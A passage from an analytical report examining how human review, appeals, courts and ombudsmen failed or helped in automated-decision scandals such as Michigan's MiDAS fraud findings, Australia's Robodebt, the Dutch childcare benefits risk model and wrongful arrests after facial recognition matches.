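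Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong, which suggests that review helped, but review still left almost 10,000 false accusations. It is hard to say how much review helped, because the table includes only accusations that the agency upheld, so it leaves out people whom an investigator cleared.

The published figures are consistent with investigators catching most of the computer's errors or none of them. Suppose the computer flags 100 people and is wrong about 85. If an investigator upholds all 15 correct flags and 12 of the wrong ones, 44% of the resulting findings are wrong, even though the investigator caught 73 of the 85 errors (86%), a far higher share than most reviewers caught in the laboratory. But the agency may have sent investigators the cases with stronger evidence. If only 44% of those flags were wrong to begin with, investigators who approved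 every one would have produced the same error rate.

Partway through its review of cases with staff involvement, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the reasons for the reversals.

| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
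| The agency reached the claimant and got new information | 15% |
| Information on file had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5% |
| An appeal body had sent the case back | 0.5% |

Averaging a person's quarterly wages across every week can make an honest claim look fraudulent. If someone earns $2,600 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then loses the job, averaging assigns them $200 in each of the 13 weeks, including the nine in which they truthfully reported no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who carefully applied the same method would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer. Spending longer on the file would have helped only if the investigator also asked the employer for weekly figures, which employers were often slow to supply.

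Closer reading could have prevented some of the other errors. About 340 cases, 5% of the reversals, involved no overpayment, and without an overpayment there can be no fraud, so an investigator should have noticed these errors. A successful phone call to the claimant might have prevented another 15%, about 1,000 cases.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and it re-examined the old ones after federal officials, including Michigan congressman Sander Levin, raised concerns. It settled a lawsuit over the computer's findings in early 2017, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). By then a new state law barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused,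 and that those covered by a later $20 million settlement had waited nearly nine years for it.

The law deals with cases the computer decided alone, but 44% of findings were wrong even when people had been involved. The ban on averaging may have prevented more errors than the requirement for a person to check. In 2021, when staff had to review every accusation, a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people were still calling every day about similar problems. One lawyer's calls aren't enough to establish how common those problems were.

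### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with annual income. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax records and averaged annual income to look for overpayments going back to 2010–11, as the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* and Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explain. A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then spend six months on benefits with no income. Averaging would spread the pay over all 26 fortnights, so the student would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

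Officials had previously gathered evidence from employers, which would have shown when the student worked. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof, according to The New Daily (2023), so people had to disprove their debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had held several years earlier. The department had removed the step at which an official was most likely to discover the mistake, and a person whose former employer had closed might have had no way to correct it.

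In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its lawyers about the plan. They advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful*, but the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. In January 2015 the human services minister, Marise Payne, received a brief that mentioned that the law might need to change. The Department of Social Services received more legal advice in 2018, which The New Daily describes as "catastrophic" for the scheme. That advice stayed in draft, and lawyers admitted to the commission that leaving advice in draft was common practice.

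An impact assessment is supposed to produce a written warning of this kind before launch. In Australia, officials identified the defect in time, but nobody with the power to stop the project acted on it. A questionnaire with a question about the scheme's legal basis might have made the advice harder to conceal, particularly if the department had to publish its answers. It would not have helped if the same officials had answered that the scheme was lawful.

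Robodebt continued despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging and inquiries by several oversight bodies, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A tribunal decision settles one person's debt, so the department could accept it and keep averaging everyone else's income. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging. That month the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared a debt against Deanna Amato invalid in a case that Victoria Legal Aid had helped to bring.

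A class action followed. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved its settlement in June 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against roughly 433,000 people. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, heard from 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), the report also made damning comments on the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the national information commissioner. People might have expected both watchdogs to intervene.

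### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities, which pay childcare benefits, introduced a model that gave each application a risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how it worked, drawing mainly on investigations by the data protection authority and parliament. The model compared new applications with past ones that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and added points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant for review.

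The Dutch civil servant reviewing an application could label the parent a fraudster but did not know why the risk score was high, and so could not tell whether the reason was a bad one, such as the parent's nationality. Unlike Canada's visa officers, the Dutch reviewers knew that the system had rated the application high-risk. This could make them suspicious, but they had no way to check whether the suspicion was justified.

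The authorities also suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone, so even a perfect review would have come after the harm had begun. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer.

The authorities could then reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a mistake as small as a missing signature or a late payment to the nursery. If a family owed more than €3,000, staff assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the family pay in instalments. A civil servant who applied the rules correctly could therefore still bankrupt an honest family. The authorities also had to show that their fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

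Staff also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Human review is a poor safeguard against a biased model when the reviewers have the same bias.

The tax authorities did not assess the model's effects on human rights before using it. An assessment would probably have caught the citizenship factor, which was listed among the model's inputs. Amsterdam's designers later left nationality out of Smart Check for this reason. But an assessment limited to the model could have missed the €3,000 rule and the harsh recovery policy, which had far more effect on how much a flagged family lost.

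About 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021. Nobody has established how many of them the model selected, and Amnesty International describes the model as only one part of the scandal. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and the affair became public in 2018. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented, and the government resigned the next month. Officials promised at least €30,000 to each parent wrongly accused of fraud, but some faced years of waiting. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

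### Wrongful arrests after a face match

US police who use facial recognition usually work under a rule that a match is only a lead. A policy template from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), for example, states that the process "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest. Several people, including a detective, a witness and the judge who signs the warrant, may therefore examine a match before police arrest anyone.

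Washington Post reporters found at least 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly against the departments' own policies, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. This was nearly two thirds of the 23 departments whose records were detailed enough to judge, according to *AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests*. Because the reporters could judge only those 23, the national rate may be quite different.

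The usual checks failed partly because they were not independent of the software. As with the Australian passport software, an innocent person returned by a search often looks like the real offender, and a detective or witness sees the same resemblance. The other pictures in a photo lineup usually show people who look less like the suspect, which makes the software's choice stand out. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler count at least seven people whom police arrested after such a lineup. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested.

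In St. Louis, police showed photos to a security guard who had suffered brain damage in an assault. He said he could not remember details but eventually picked out Christopher Gatlin, whose picture the software had returned. Gatlin needed more than two years to clear his name. When a witness agrees with the software under these conditions, the case file appears to contain two identifications, but the second adds almost nothing to the evidence.

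Independent evidence was often easy to find. In six of the eight wrongful arrests the Post examined, police had not checked the arrested person's alibi, according to the Washington Examiner's *Police relied on AI recognition software in 8 criminal arrests*. In other cases, the person arrested visibly differed from the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams in New York was eight inches taller than the suspect.

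Some officers did not know how weak the lead was. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, one of whom ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the identification came from facial recognition, but told the other two counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives in those two counties had no reason to apply a rule about software matches, though they could have asked who had recognized her and whether she had been in Maryland.

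In another case, the judge allegedly did not see evidence against issuing a warrant. Robert Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, Florida, spent a night in jail in 2024 on a warrant obtained by police in Jacksonville Beach, who suspected him of trying to abduct a child at a McDonald's. An investigator had described the facial recognition result as a "93% match", according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). Such a score measures how similar two images look to the software, not the probability that they show the same person, and a search of millions of photos can return several strangers with high scores. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant left out the poor quality of the image, licence plate data indicating that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county, and physical differences between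 the two men. These are one side's allegations in a continuing lawsuit.

The ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* put the number of known US cases at 15 in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine in March. Two more recent reports could raise the ACLU's figure to 16 or 17. One, Payne's (2026) *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes the case of a Jacksonville man identified as "Nick". The other concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested over a fraudulent check. Osorio was not on the ACLU's spring list of 14, but he may be the fifteenth case in its June count.

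These counts are almost certainly too low. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* points out that investigators often write only that a suspect was "identified", so a defendant may never learn that software was involved. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, but the ACLU added her case to its list only in 2026. Nobody knows how many facial recognition searches US police carry out, so the counts can't be turned into an error rate.

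Courts have begun to give the rule some force. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also held that Kilmer did not have automatic immunity at this stage. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. The risk of personal liability could make detectives check alibis, but it does little to change a department that routinely accepts uncorroborated matches. The Post found at least four cases in Florence in which police accepted such matches.

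Detroit changed its procedure under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, another man its police had wrongly arrested. Officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup. This rule is more precise than a general instruction to treat a match as a lead, because it excludes the combination that misled police most often. Indiana has put a similar rule into law. Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

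All three known wrongful arrests in Detroit happened in the five years before the settlement, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the settlement helped. At that rate, there would be about a 30% chance of seeing none in the next two years even if nothing had changed. Some cases also take years to become public.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven software helped the US military strike targets in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released any findings by late November, so outsiders can't establish whether the software suggested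 the school as a target, who reviewed the target or what information that person had.

### How the harm came to light

Appeals, the form of human review closest to the person affected, missed most of the harm in the benefits cases. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud findings from the MiDAS period, but people did not contest another 62,784. The agency later reversed about 44,000 of those, or about 70%.

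The agency had also withdrawn 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge in August 2015. Its staff upheld the fraud finding in 8% of the first 7,328 they re-examined, according to FOX 17 (2015). Even counting all 8,500 as appeals, people contested fewer than one finding in five.

Many people probably gave up because they did not know what to contest. Martin learned about the mismatch only at the end of her case, and Dutch parents could not find out which document was missing. Others may have lacked the time or money to appeal.

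Successful appeals did not stop the systems either. Correcting one decision is enough when a caseworker makes an unusual mistake, but when an agency applies a faulty rule to everyone, each successful appeal is a sign that thousands of similar decisions may be wrong. Australia's department repeatedly lost appeals over income averaging and kept using the method. It already had the appeal decisions, so it could easily have tested the method by counting how many appeals succeeded on the same ground.

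| Case | Who raised the alarm | What ended or restricted the practice | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Claimants, lawyers, journalists and a member of Congress | The agency's change of policy in August 2015 | 22 months |
| Robodebt | Tribunals, legal aid lawyers, journalists and campaigners | A government announcement in November 2019, during a Federal Court case | More than four years |
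| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, lawyers, whistle-blowers, the ombudsman and journalists | Public exposure from 2018 and a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 | About seven years from the model's launch to the inquiry's report |
| Face matches in Detroit | The people arrested and their lawyers | A court settlement in 2024 | About five years from the first known arrest |

Courts had more power than appeal bodies to change a practice, but they did not always use it. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the tax authorities' all-or-nothing reading of the benefit rules until October 2019, so many parents who took their cases to court lost. The Australian and Detroit cases led to changes. Lawyers who could challenge a general problem through one client's case helped bring those changes about. The Conversation credits the Robodebt remedy to a combination of activism, journalism, political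 scrutiny and legal aid.

Ombudsmen had a mixed record. The Dutch ombudsman described the problem three years before parliament's inquiry reported, but could only recommend changes. In Australia, the Royal Commission criticised the ombudsman. Journalists were often better at connecting individual complaints. A person with one false debt may think it is an isolated error, and so may the official who handles the complaint. Both are more likely to suspect the system when a newspaper reports hundreds of debts with the same cause.
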